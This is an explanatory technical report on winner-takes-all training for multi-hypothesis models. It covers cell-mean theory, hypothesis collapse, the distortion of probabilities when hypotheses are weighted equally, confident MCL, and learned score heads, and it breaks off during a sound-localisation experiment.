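# Confidence and out-of-distribution detection in multi-hypothesis models trained with winner-takes-all losses

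## How winner-takes-all training yields several predictions

Winner-takes-all (WTA) training is a machine-learning method for tasks in which one input has several acceptable answers. The model, usually a neural network, gives K predictions, called hypotheses, for each input instead of one. For each training example, the procedure compares all K hypotheses with the observed answer and corrects only the closest one, the winner. Methods built on this rule are known as multiple choice learning (MCL) and are used in image segmentation, traffic forecasting, sound localisation and, more recently, text generation.

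The result is a set of varied predictions. Anyone acting on them also needs to know how far to trust them. This report describes which confidence signals are available from such a model, what each one measures, and whether any of them can be used to detect an input unlike the training data.

### Why a single prediction lands on the average

Take a cyclist riding into a roundabout, the example with which Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, introduce the problem. The cyclist will most likely go straight on, but may also keep circling or turn right, and the camera images do not settle which. Suppose a network has to output one future position, and its training minimises the squared distance between that position and the observed one. For such an input the network has exactly one best output, the probability-weighted mean of all the places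 where the cyclist might be. To see why, write Y for the uncertain answer, m for its mean given the input x, and c for the prediction:

E‖Y − c‖² = E‖Y − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on c. The second is zero only when c = m.

Predicting the mean of the possible answers minimizes the expected squared error, but the mean can be an answer that never occurs. More data does not change this. If the answer is −1 half the time and +1 the other half, the best single prediction is 0, which is never right and has a squared error of 1 every time. *Learning in an Uncertain World* (Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with two well-separated bell curves, whose overall mean falls in the gap between them. When the output is an image, averaging over distinct futures produces blur. Other losses lead to similar compromises. *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning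 for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2016) shows a segmentation network that labels one animal as part horse and part cow, and captioning networks that produce safe, generic sentences.

### The loss and one training step

Let f₁(x), …, f_K(x) be the hypotheses for input x, let y be the observed answer, and let ℓ be any ordinary loss, such as squared distance. The WTA loss is

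L(x, y) = min over k of ℓ(fₖ(x), y)

With hypotheses at −1 and +1, the loss in the example above is zero whichever answer turns up. One step of training, in the form that Lee and colleagues gave it for deep networks, goes as follows:

1. A forward pass computes all K hypotheses.
2. The procedure evaluates ℓ for each of them against y. The hypothesis with the lowest value is the winner, and an arbitrary rule breaks ties.
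3. Backpropagation sends the gradient of the loss through the winner. The other K − 1 hypotheses get a gradient of zero.

In many current models, the hypotheses share most of the network and differ only in their last layers, the heads, so adding a few more heads adds little computation. The shared layers learn from every example, while each head learns only from the examples it wins.

Real data sets rarely contain the same input twice with different answers; a given set of camera images, for example, has only one recorded continuation. Makansi and colleagues point out that the framework therefore has to generalise across inputs. If one cyclist goes straight on and another turns right in a very similar scene, different heads win the two examples, and the network learns to output both futures for any scene of that sort.

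### Cells and their means

Where do the hypotheses end up? Fix an input x and its K hypotheses. Leaving ties aside, every possible answer lies closest to one of them. The cell of hypothesis k is the set of answers for which it would win:

cell k = { y : ℓ(fₖ(x), y) < ℓ(fⱼ(x), y) for every j ≠ k }

Under squared distance these are Voronoi cells, regions with straight borders halfway between neighbouring hypotheses. The expected WTA loss for this input is then a sum with one term per cell:

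Σₖ ∫ over cell k of ‖fₖ(x) − y‖² p(y | x) dy

Now hold the cells still for a moment. Each hypothesis appears in one term only, and that term is the old single-prediction problem, restricted to a cell. Setting its derivative to zero gives

fₖ(x) = ∫ over cell k of y p(y | x) dy ÷ ∫ over cell k of p(y | x) dy = E[Y | x, Y in cell k]

So each hypothesis sits at the mean of the answers in its cell. Moving a hypothesis also moves the cell's borders, but this doesn't change the loss to first order, because an answer on a border is equally far from the hypotheses on either side.

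Rupprecht and colleagues extended this result to WTA networks by adapting an older theorem about such tessellations. Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, state its conditions more precisely. The network must be flexible enough to place its hypotheses well for each input separately, and the cell must have nonzero probability. The theorem does not constrain where the hypothesis of an empty cell lies.

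If the answer is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the best single prediction is ½, with an expected squared error of 1/12. With two hypotheses, the best positions are ¼ and ¾, and the expected squared error of the closer one is 1/48. Trained networks come close to the theory, at least on toy problems. Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning*, trained a small network with 20 hypotheses to predict points in a square whose four quadrants became more or less probable as the input changed. Each hypothesis lay near the mean of the sample points in its cell.

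The cell-mean condition is necessary for an optimum but does not guarantee one. Suppose the answers 0, 4 and 10 are equally likely and the model has two hypotheses. Hypotheses at 2 and 10 satisfy the condition, with an average squared error of about 2.7. Hypotheses at 0 and 7 also satisfy it, but their error is 6. Training that reaches the second arrangement stays there because each hypothesis is already at the mean of the answers it wins.

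K-means clustering assigns each data point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. WTA training alternates the same two steps, but its centres are functions of the input, so every x has its own set of them, and each example moves the winner by a gradient step rather than all the way to the mean. As in k-means, the outcome depends on the starting positions. Perera, Letzelter and colleagues (2024) note in *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning* that finding the best arrangement is also NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known.

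### Hypothesis collapse and its remedies

The worst of these weaknesses is hypothesis collapse. A hypothesis that never wins gets no gradient, so its head does not improve and it keeps losing. If random initialization places one hypothesis closest to every training answer, that hypothesis gets all the updates, and the model can end up as a single-prediction model with K − 1 idle heads. Makansi and colleagues illustrate a milder case with eight hypotheses and three true answers. One hypothesis settles on the third answer, one gets stuck midway between the first and second, and the other six never move. Idle heads still produce outputs when the model is used, but these outputs are meaningless.

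How often collapse happens seems to depend on the task. Letzelter and Fontaine's team saw none when they trained five hypotheses to locate sounds, which they attribute to the random variation between training batches. Perera and colleagues saw it with some random seeds when they trained networks to separate overlapping voices. With two speakers, the standard deviation of speech quality across seeds was 0.59 decibels under plain WTA training and 0.13 under their own method.

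The remedies all let hypotheses other than the winner learn something. Rupprecht and colleagues' relaxed WTA gives the winner a weight of 1 − ε in the loss and divides the remaining ε equally among the others, with ε = 0.05 in their experiments. Every head now moves. But the small extra pull on a losing head comes from all answers everywhere, so it points towards the overall average, the very place that WTA training was meant to avoid. Makansi and colleagues find that surplus hypotheses gather there and form a cluster of predictions where no true answer lies. In Perera and colleagues' tests on ten standard regression data sets, with five hypotheses and ε = 0.1, the cost is easy to see on the largest set, Year: the error of the nearest hypothesis was 9.09 under relaxed WTA and 4.82 under the plain version. (The same pull often improved the accuracy of the model's mean prediction, which is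 no surprise.)

Another option is to update the n closest hypotheses instead of one, which Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli (2012) proposed as a variant in *Multiple Choice Learning*. This reduces specialisation. With n = K, every predictor trains on every example, as in an ordinary ensemble, and Lee and colleagues found in image classification that the best of the predictions was most often right at n = 1. Makansi and colleagues therefore start with n = K and gradually lower n to 1. Each reduction frees some hypotheses from a compromise between several answers, and once n reaches 1, none are pulled towards the average. They note that a hypothesis can still be left stranded in unusual cases.

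Annealed MCL, the method of Perera and colleagues, replaces the hard choice of a winner with weights that depend on distance and on a temperature T:

wₖ = exp(−ℓ(fₖ(x), y) / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−ℓ(fⱼ(x), y) / T)

At a high temperature, the weights are nearly equal and all hypotheses move together to the overall mean. As T falls towards zero, the weights approach 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest, which is the plain WTA rule. Between these extremes, the hypotheses split into progressively smaller groups. Under squared distance, the first split comes when T drops below twice the largest variance of the answers in any direction, which is T = 2 in the example with −1 and +1. The hypotheses split earlier for inputs with more widely scattered answers. Annealed training brought the nearest hypothesis closer to the truth than plain WTA training did on seven of the ten regression data sets. The three exceptions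 were all small data sets, and several of the differences in either direction lie within the variation between runs. Annealing also adds a cooling schedule to tune, and slow cooling can lengthen training.

### From shortlists to language models

Guzman-Rivera and colleagues developed the method to produce shortlists of predictions, not to estimate uncertainty. A photo-editing tool, for example, might show a user several ways to cut an object out of its background and let them choose, or one program might pass several candidates to another that ranks them. Guzman-Rivera and colleagues proposed scoring a set of predictions by its best member, and called this the "oracle" loss because choosing that member requires knowing the truth. Before the method was applied to deep learning, they used it with structured support vector machines, which learn to score whole outputs such as segmentations. Their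 algorithm alternated between assigning examples to predictors and retraining each predictor on the examples assigned to it. They also saw a drawback in the loss, which is zero if one prediction in the set is exactly right, no matter what the others are.

Deep networks can take weeks to train once, so retraining them repeatedly was impractical. Lee and colleagues instead chose the winner within each gradient step, so that all the networks trained at the same time. On small image-classification tasks, their method matched the older algorithm in a fifth of the time. When they trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, most of the networks specialized in certain classes without being assigned them. A year later, Rupprecht and colleagues put the hypotheses into one network with several outputs and gave the explanation in terms of cells.

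Letzelter, Malard and colleagues (2025) show a different form of the averaging problem in language modelling in *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling*. They generated each sequence from one of two random processes. A model with standard training learned roughly the average of the two sets of transition probabilities, while one with two hypotheses recovered both. For captioning real audio, they fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, which has 8.4 billion parameters. Its output head alone has some 640 million, too many to copy K times, so each hypothesis gets its own low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. The winner is the adapter that gives the whole reference caption the highest probability. They use relaxed or annealed weights to guard against collapse.

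*SimpliHuMoN* (Agrawal and Schwing, 2026) still uses the plain loss to predict how people will walk and move their limbs. It takes the minimum over K proposed futures and has no other mechanism for making them diverse. It reports the error of the best proposal, out of 20 for walking paths and 7 for body poses. *Compote* (Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2026) trains several heads with an annealed loss to predict an online shopper's next item from a catalogue of about 25,000, since one purchase history can lead to quite different parts of the catalogue.

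### Kinds of uncertainty and how to measure them

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty) arises when one input allows several answers. The cyclist at the roundabout is an example, and more recordings of roundabouts would not remove the ambiguity. Ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) comes from too little relevant training data. If a network has trained only on roundabouts, its predictions about ski slopes are uncertain for this reason, and training on pictures of ski slopes would help. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a ski slope for that network. WTA training addresses ambiguity, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents it under that heading.

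Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model assigns events a probability of 30%, they happen about 30% of the time. A plain WTA model can't be calibrated in this sense because it outputs only K points, without probabilities. Some later models add a score to each hypothesis, which is a learned estimate of its chance of winning.

Four measures recur in the experiments.

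**Oracle error** is the error of the best hypothesis, chosen using the ground truth. It is the WTA loss computed on test data, and it ignores the other hypotheses and any probabilities attached to them.

**Earth mover's distance** compares the whole predicted distribution with the true one. It treats each distribution as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. If a model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 10, and the answer is always 0, the oracle error is 0 but the earth mover's distance is 5, because half the earth has to travel ten units. Computing the distance requires the true distribution, or at least all the true answers for an input, which are seldom available in real data. Makansi and colleagues built a synthetic data set of cars and pedestrians so that they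 could compute it.

Oracle error and earth mover's distance can move in opposite directions. With up to three sounds playing at once, Letzelter and Fontaine's team raised the number of hypotheses, K, from 3 to 20 in a model with scores. The oracle error fell from 13.4 to 5.8 degrees, while the earth mover's distance rose slightly, from 21.0 to 22.6. More guesses make it easier for one to land near the truth, so oracle errors can be compared fairly only at equal K.

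**Negative log-likelihood** is the average of −log p̂(y | x) over the test examples, where p̂ is the model's predicted probability density. Lower is better, and a model that assigns almost no density to the observed answer gets a very high value. Computing it takes only one observed answer per input, but the model must predict a density rather than just a list of points.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates OOD inputs from normal ones. A detector here is any number computed from a model that should be higher for OOD inputs. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can have a high AUROC even if its scores make no sense as probabilities.

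A model with an excellent oracle error can still give its user twenty answers and no way to tell which to prepare for. A low oracle error on familiar data also doesn't show how good the hypotheses are on unfamiliar data, and Perera and colleagues left the evaluation of annealed MCL on out-of-distribution (OOD) samples to future work. We therefore also need to know whether a user can tell how likely each answer is and when an input is unfamiliar.

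## Why unweighted hypotheses overstate rare outcomes

The obvious way to read a bare list of K hypotheses is to give each one probability 1/K, but this gives unlikely answers too much weight. The MCL literature calls this problem "overconfidence", but also uses the word for a different fault. In the regression work of Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues, it means that the hypotheses over-represent rare events, which is a fault in the weights between hypotheses. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) deals with classification, where each hypothesis is a full list of class probabilities. There, the word refers to a fault in the probabilities inside one hypothesis, where a head gives some class a high probability even when the image belongs to a class the head has never learned. Both faults come from the same gap in the WTA loss.

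### From 90/10 to 50/50

Suppose the answer is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, and the model has two hypotheses. The WTA loss is zero when one hypothesis is 0 and the other is 10. Weighting them equally gives each a probability of 0.5, which is five times the true probability of the rare answer. The average of the two hypotheses is 5, while the true mean is 1.

The earth mover's distance between this forecast and the truth is 4, because 0.4 of the probability must move ten units. A single prediction at 1, a value that never occurs, has a distance of only 1.8. By this measure, the average prediction that WTA training was supposed to improve on describes the distribution better than the equally weighted pair, even though the pair has zero oracle error.

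If the rare answer had a probability of 0.4 or 0.001 instead of 0.1, both hypotheses would end up in the same places. Rupprecht and colleagues' theorem places each hypothesis at the mean of its cell, and computing that mean involves dividing by the cell's probability, so the probability cancels. A rare answer supplies fewer gradient steps, so its hypothesis converges more slowly, but to the same point. An input with a 90/10 split between the answers therefore produces the same outputs as one with a 50/50 split, and no later calculation on those outputs can distinguish the two inputs.

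Adding hypotheses helps a little when the answers fill a range. Suppose the answer falls in one interval of length 1 with probability 0.9 and in another, far away and equally long, with probability 0.1, and is uniform within each. With a evenly spaced hypotheses in the first interval and b in the second, the expected squared error is

0.9/(12a²) + 0.1/(12b²)

For a fixed number of hypotheses, the expected loss is smallest when the common interval gets about 2.1 times as many as the rare one, which is the cube root of 9, the ratio of their probabilities. Out of 30 hypotheses, 20 go to the common interval and 10 to the rare one. Weighting them equally gives the rare interval a probability of one third, although its true probability is one tenth. The density of hypotheses therefore reflects which outcomes are more probable, but understates how much more probable they are.

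### Surplus hypotheses

If a third hypothesis is added to the first example, the loss is zero wherever it lies, whether at 5 or at −400, because the other two already match the only possible answers. With equal weights, a third of the predicted probability falls on an answer that cannot occur.

Nguyen, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection With Multiple-Hypotheses Predictions*, prove a general version of this in their appendix. Their hypotheses are bell curves rather than points, so each one gives high probability density to the region around it. The argument runs as follows:

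1. The training set is finite, so there is a largest number c of different answers recorded for any one input.
2. With c hypotheses, a sufficiently flexible model can centre one on every recorded answer and fit the training data as closely as one likes.
3. Add more hypotheses, placed so that none of them is the best one for any training example.
4. The WTA loss counts only the best hypothesis for each example, so its value does not change.

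The larger model therefore does just as well on the training loss, even though its extra hypotheses may fall in regions that contain no data. This was a problem for Nguyen and colleagues, who wanted to detect anomalies, because a stray hypothesis could make a defect look normal.

The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training leads to them. It also assumes a finite list of answers. If the answers fill a continuous range, moving an idle hypothesis into that range would lower the loss, so the best arrangement has no idle hypotheses. Hypothesis collapse can still leave one idle. Most real data sets record one answer per input, so c is 1, and every hypothesis but one would be surplus for a network that could memorise its training set.

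A second proof in the same appendix covers the relaxed WTA loss, which gives the losing hypotheses a small weight ε. Changing ε only moves the model between the plain loss, where surplus hypotheses can be misplaced, and a state in which all hypotheses sit at the overall mean. In the example with answers 0 and 10, with three hypotheses and ε = 0.05, the surplus hypothesis settles at the mean, 1. The hypothesis for the common answer shifts by only 0.03, but the one for the rare answer shifts from 10 to about 8.1 because it loses nine examples for every one it wins.

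Nguyen and colleagues also show the effect on a toy data set of two half-moons, where the set of possible answers changes abruptly at certain inputs. Near those inputs, both the plain and the relaxed loss left predictions in empty regions. A mixture density network, which predicts a weighted sum of bell curves, had this problem much less. Its weights must sum to one, so any weight on an empty region lowers the density at the real answers and raises the loss. WTA training has no such constraint across hypotheses.

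### What happens to class probabilities

In classification, each head k outputs a probability pₖ(y) for every class y, and the usual loss is −log pₖ(y) for the observed class. The cell of a head is then the set of classes to which it gives more probability than any other head does. Write q(y) for the true probability of class y given the input, and Qₖ for the total true probability of the classes in cell k. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues extend the cell-mean theorem to this case. At the optimum,

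pₖ(y) = q(y) / Qₖ for classes in cell k, and 0 for all others.

Head k contributes −Σ q(y) log pₖ(y) to the expected loss, where the sum runs only over the classes in its own cell. Probability it gives to classes outside the cell does nothing to reduce this loss, which is lowest when the head divides all its probability among its own classes in proportion to q. As in regression, the head's optimal prediction doesn't depend on the cell's total probability.

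With two heads and three classes of probability 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the best arrangement assigns the first class to one head and the remaining two to the other. The first head gives its class probability 1, and the second gives its classes 2/3 and 1/3. The plain average of the two heads is 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which overstates both of the less likely classes by two-thirds. In general, averaging multiplies the true probability of a class by 1/(K Qₖ), where K is the number of heads and Qₖ is the total probability of the classes in head k's cell. This inflates classes in small cells and deflates those in large ones. Weighting the heads by 0.7 and 0.3 would restore the true distribution exactly.

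Castres Saint Martin and colleagues also work out how low the loss can go. Substituting the optimal probabilities gives

lowest expected WTA loss = H(q) − H(Q)

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log p. The first term, the Bayes loss, is the lowest log loss that any single predictor could reach. The second is the uncertainty about which head will win. In the example, with natural logarithms, the Bayes loss is 0.80, the entropy of the cell masses 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.61, and the WTA loss is 0.19. The model gets this discount for free, because the loss never charges it for not knowing which head to believe. A WTA loss below the Bayes loss is therefore no sign of better probabilities.

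The formula also explains the arrangement of the cells, because the loss is lowest when they divide the probability as evenly as possible. Grouping the first class with the third would give a loss of 0.30, and grouping it with the second would give 0.48. If the cells could be exactly equal, every factor 1/(K Qₖ) would be 1 and the plain average would be right. A class with a probability of 0.7 rules this out because it cannot be divided between heads, but a large shopping catalogue comes close to allowing it. With three to five heads on video-game purchases, each head won within 1.6 percentage points of an equal share of the test cases. The test loss plus log K, which should stay constant if the cells are balanced, stayed between 8.32 and 8.41. These shares are averages over all shoppers, though, so the cells may be less even for an individual shopper.

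Castres Saint Martin and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, ranking the classes by the highest probability any head gives them preserves their true order, except when two classes each have a head to themselves. Both then get probability 1, however unequal their true probabilities are, as in the 90/10 example. The cells do not overlap, so averaging the heads gives the same ranking. In theory, then, averaging should usually pick out the most likely class, but in image classification it fails badly.

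### Confident heads outside their speciality

Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained five small networks with the WTA loss on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The oracle error, the share of images that no network labelled correctly, was 4.4%, compared with 10.7% for an independent ensemble of five networks that each trained on all the data. The top-1 error, the share of images for which the class with the highest average probability was wrong, was 60.4%, compared with 15.3% for the independent ensemble.

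A photograph usually has one correct class. One head wins it, and the other four are surplus hypotheses for that image. Their cells have zero probability, so the theorem says nothing about their outputs, and training never corrects them. The second kind of overconfidence is thus the surplus-hypothesis problem again, with a confident wrong label in place of a stray point. The published accuracies for each class show how far the specialisation went:

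| Class | Plain MCL, best head | Plain MCL, second-best | Confident MCL, best head | Confident MCL, second-best | Independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 93.6% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 12.2% | 85.5–86.6% |
| Automobile | 96.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 9.0% | 90.3–90.7% |
| Bird | 99.9% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 4.1% | 74.5–76.5% |
| Cat | 95.6% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 2.6% | 66.1–68.5% |
| Deer | 97.5% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 23.6% | 85.8–86.3% |
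| Dog | 97.0% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 15.8% | 75.0–77.5% |
| Frog | 97.7% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 7.1% | 90.1–91.4% |
| Horse | 97.2% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 86.3–87.3% |
| Ship | 97.2% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 90.7–91.7% |
| Truck | 97.4% | 0.0% | 96.1% | 28.0% | 89.3–90.4% |

The high figures for plain MCL overstate how well its heads classify images. One head got 99.9% of birds right and every image of the other nine classes wrong, which is about what it would score by labelling every image a bird. With ten heads instead of five, the oracle error fell to 0.00% while the top-1 error rose to 76.9%. Ten heads would also have an oracle error of zero if each gave every image the same label and no two heads used the same one.

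Confident MCL gives the losing heads something to learn. For each training image:

1. All heads compute their class probabilities.
2. The procedure chooses the winner w that makes the total loss below as low as possible.
3. The winner trains on the true label as usual.
4. Every other head trains to bring its probabilities closer to the uniform distribution U, which gives all classes the same probability.

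L = −log p_w(y) + β Σ over k ≠ w of KL(U ‖ pₖ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Once a head's output is flat, it no longer shifts the average towards a wrong class.

This change alone cut the top-1 error from 60.4% to 15.7% and left the oracle error almost unchanged at 4.5%. That removed the failure but did not beat the independent ensemble. Confident MCL beat it, with a top-1 error of 14.8%, once the networks also randomly shared features from their early layers, so that each learned from more than its own speciality. Replacing the exact penalty with a random label for each losing head, which has the same effect on average, barely changed the top-1 error but lowered the oracle error from 5.1% to 3.3%. The advantage grew with larger networks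 (20-layer ResNets), where the top-1 error was 8.8% for confident MCL, 10.2% for the independent ensemble and 53.4% for plain MCL. A partial remedy that needs less computation is to update the best four of the five small networks on each image in plain MCL, which also brought its top-1 error down to 15.7%, with an oracle error of 5.8%.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

The uniform penalty corrects the ranking of the classes better than their probabilities. Kim, Jung and Park (2021), in *Auxiliary Class Based Multiple Choice Learning*, give the example of a dog head and an airplane head. Shown an airplane, the airplane head gives the right class probability 1 and the dog head gives both classes ½. The average is ¾, even though the answer is certain. With five heads and ten classes, the same calculation gives 0.28. Kim and colleagues trained such a pair on dog and airplane photographs,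 and its average confidence was close to 0.75 although it was right about 97% of the time.

For ambiguous inputs, the size of the distortion follows from the loss. Take β = 1 and heads flexible enough to reach the optimum. Each head then learns from the true label when it wins and from the uniform distribution when it loses, so its best output is q(y) on its own cell plus (1 − Qₖ)/C on each of the C classes. Averaging over the heads makes the cell masses drop out:

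average probability of class y = q(y)/K + (1 − 1/K)/C

This average is a mixture of the true distribution and a uniform one. It always ranks the classes correctly, and with two classes and two heads it gives 70/30 in the 90/10 case instead of a tie. But the rare outcome still gets too much probability, 30% instead of 10%.

To fix this, Kim and colleagues add an output for "none of this head's classes" and train the losing heads to put all their probability on it. At test time, they discard this output, average the remaining probabilities across heads and rescale the result to sum to one. On the dogs and airplanes, confidence rose to nearly 1 while top-1 error only fell from 3.21% to 3.12%, which shows how little can be inferred about calibration from top-1 error.

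Training the losing heads may also help with unfamiliar inputs. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers from the SVHN data set. The heads of confident MCL mostly gave spread-out probabilities, whereas those of plain MCL and the independent ensemble were often confident. The evidence is a set of histograms for this one pair of data sets, with no detection rate. Most heads also give spread-out probabilities for familiar images outside their speciality, so a detector would have to check that no head is confident rather than rely on the output of one.

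### The cost in diversity

A head that loses on an ambiguous image may still have a sensible second guess. The uniform penalty flattens that guess into equal probabilities, which are useless as an alternative answer. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Versatile Multiple Choice Learning and Its Application to Vision Computing*, call the penalty a "double-edged sword" and instead learn a weight for each head. In their tests on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the oracle error was 24.4% for plain MCL, 26.8% for confident MCL and 26.5% for an independent ensemble, so confident MCL had lost the benefit of specialised heads. On CIFAR-10, where the corresponding errors were 2.4%, 3.0% and 7.2%, it kept most of that benefit.

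Kim and colleagues found a smaller drawback. They tried several numbers of winners per image and kept the best setting for each method. Confident MCL had a lower oracle error than the independent ensemble on all three of their data sets, with each of three network designs. Its top-1 advantage was less consistent. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its top-1 error was slightly higher than the independent ensemble's with all three designs, for example 39.2% against 38.0% with a 34-layer ResNet. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but in both sets of results the gains on CIFAR-10 did not carry over reliably to tasks with many classes.

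Confident MCL has no direct counterpart in regression with point predictions. A losing head in a classifier can spread its probability over all classes, but a point hypothesis always predicts a single value. Its weight can change, however. In the first example, weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 on the hypotheses at 0, at 10 and in the empty region would give the correct distribution without moving any of them. Those weights are the probabilities of the three cells, so the model needs another output to estimate them.

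## Learning the probability that each hypothesis wins

A score head gives each hypothesis a second output that estimates its probability of winning. Training it requires no extra data, because the WTA loss already identifies the winner for every training example. The winner gets the label 1 and every other hypothesis gets 0. The same idea has other names, such as "mode probabilities" in driving models.

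### The choice network

In classification, Tian and colleagues learned the weights with a choice network. It takes features from the early layers of all the classifiers and outputs one weight per classifier, using a softmax so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Its label for each training image is the index of the winning classifier. The final prediction is the weighted sum of the classifiers' probabilities. This sum would recover the true distribution if the weights were the cell probabilities. Mixture-of-experts models combine networks in a similar way, but their weighting network has no label for the right expert and learns only from the combined prediction.

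The full method, versatile MCL, had a top-1 error of 12.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for confident MCL, 15.7% for an independent ensemble and 58.6% for plain MCL. Its oracle error was 1.4%, lower than plain MCL's 2.4%, so it improved the ranking without reducing diversity. On CIFAR-100 it also had the lowest error of the four methods on both measures. On house numbers, the independent ensemble had a slightly lower top-1 error than versatile MCL (5.6% against 5.9%).

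The choice network accounts for only a small part of this. Versatile MCL also uses a hinge loss, which penalises the combined prediction when the right class does not lead every wrong class by a set margin. With the hinge loss and a plain average of the classifiers, the top-1 error on CIFAR-10 was already 15.1%. Adding the choice network lowered it to 13.6%, and sharing the early layers lowered it to 12.0%.

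The hinge loss also affects the weights, because they are part of the combined prediction. It pushes them towards values that put the correct class ahead of the others, so they won't necessarily settle at the probabilities of winning. Tian and colleagues show that most of the combined probabilities on CIFAR-10 are close to 1, but they do not compare these probabilities with how often the predictions are correct.

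### Why the best score is the probability of the cell

Letzelter and colleagues brought learned scores to regression in 2023 with resilient MCL (rMCL). Here each hypothesis has its own score head, whose output γₖ(x) passes through a sigmoid and so lies between 0 and 1. Let bₖ be 1 if hypothesis k won the example and 0 if it lost. The score loss is the binary cross-entropy, summed over the hypotheses:

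score loss = −Σₖ [ bₖ log γₖ(x) + (1 − bₖ) log(1 − γₖ(x)) ]

Fix an input and its hypotheses, and let Qₖ be the true probability that the answer falls in cell k. Hypothesis k then wins with probability Qₖ, so its expected share of the loss is

−Qₖ log γₖ − (1 − Qₖ) log(1 − γₖ)

and the derivative with respect to γₖ is

(γₖ − Qₖ) / (γₖ (1 − γₖ))

This derivative is negative when the score γₖ is below Qₖ and positive when it is above, so the loss has a single minimum at γₖ = Qₖ, the probability of the cell.

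In the 90/10 example, with answers at 0 and 10, the scores should converge to 0.9 and 0.1. The score of a surplus hypothesis falls towards 0 because its label is always 0. Unlike the hypotheses, the score heads also learn from examples where their hypothesis does not win.

Letzelter and colleagues gave this proof in their 2024 work on density estimation. The proof assumes that training has reached the global minimum of both losses and that the network is flexible enough to fit each input separately. A softmax choice network trained only on the winner's index has the same optimum.

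A score measures how likely a hypothesis is to win, not how close it will be to the answer. For example, if a model has only one hypothesis, that hypothesis always wins, so its ideal score is 1 however large its error.

The model trains both kinds of output together by minimising

total loss = WTA loss + β × score loss

with β = 1 in the rMCL experiments. The cells move as the hypotheses move, so the labels change during training. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues, who use the same kind of score head in their shopping model, recompute the labels at every step and treat them as constants in the gradient. The score loss can then influence the hypotheses only through the layers that they share with the score heads.

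### Several answers at once

A sound recording may contain several sources at the same time, so one training input can have several correct answers. In rMCL, each answer has its own winning hypothesis, and the WTA loss is the sum over the answers. A score head gets the label 1 if its hypothesis wins for at least one answer.

The score then estimates the probability that a hypothesis wins at least one answer, rather than any single one. Suppose two answers are drawn independently and the cells have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of winning at least one answer is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 for the common cell and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for the rare one. Dividing by their total gives 0.84 and 0.16, so the rare outcome again gets too much weight, though far less than under equal weighting. The distortion is small when every cell has a low probability.

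With many hypotheses and few answers, nearly all the labels are 0. Letzelter and colleagues also tried a lighter version that updates only the winners' scores and that of one randomly chosen loser. It performed about as well as the full version in their toy task, but its optimal scores are different. With 20 hypotheses and one answer, a losing head's score is updated only one time in 19 on average. Unless the loss function gives these updates more weight, a cell with probability 0.10 gets a score of 0.68 and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.16. The ratio between them shrinks from ten to one to about four to one, and rescaling the scores does not restore it.

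Using a trained rMCL model takes three steps:

1. One forward pass computes all the hypotheses and scores.
2. The procedure divides each score by the sum of the scores.
3. The user reads the result as a set of weighted points, with each hypothesis carrying its rescaled score as its probability.

In the 90/10 example, the weighted mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is the true mean. A user who needs a smooth density can place a kernel, such as a bell curve, around each point.

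### A toy task and a search for sounds

The toy task for rMCL was the square with four quadrants. As the input t goes from 0 to 1, the probability of one diagonal pair of quadrants falls from 1 to 0, while that of the other pair rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0.1, the rare pair has a probability of 10%. If 20 hypotheses were arranged optimally, about five would be in the rare pair, because in two dimensions the number of hypotheses grows with the square root of the probability. Weighting all hypotheses equally would therefore give the rare pair a probability of 25% instead of 10%.

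The learned scores were close to the share of sample points in each cell. rMCL had a lower earth mover's distance than plain WTA training near both ends of the range of t. The two were similar in the middle, where the quadrants are equally likely and equal weights are about right. Because the true distribution is known here, this is direct evidence that score heads can learn cell probabilities, at least with 100,000 training examples and a one-dimensional input.

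Letzelter and colleagues also replaced about 2% of the training points with outliers, many of them far outside the square. Some hypotheses moved out to cover these points, while the others stayed in the square. A user could then discard hypotheses with very low scores, although this would also remove hypotheses that cover rare but genuine outcomes.

The main experiment was on sound localisation. The network had to predict the directions of sounds such as coughs, slamming doors and ringing phones from short pieces of four-channel audio. The recordings were synthetic, and came from one data set without echoes and another with echoes. The models were trained on a combination of recordings with up to one, two and three simultaneous sounds, then tested on each group separately. They had five hypotheses, enough to cover three sounds, and the extra heads added only about 4,000 parameters to a network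 of 1.5 million.

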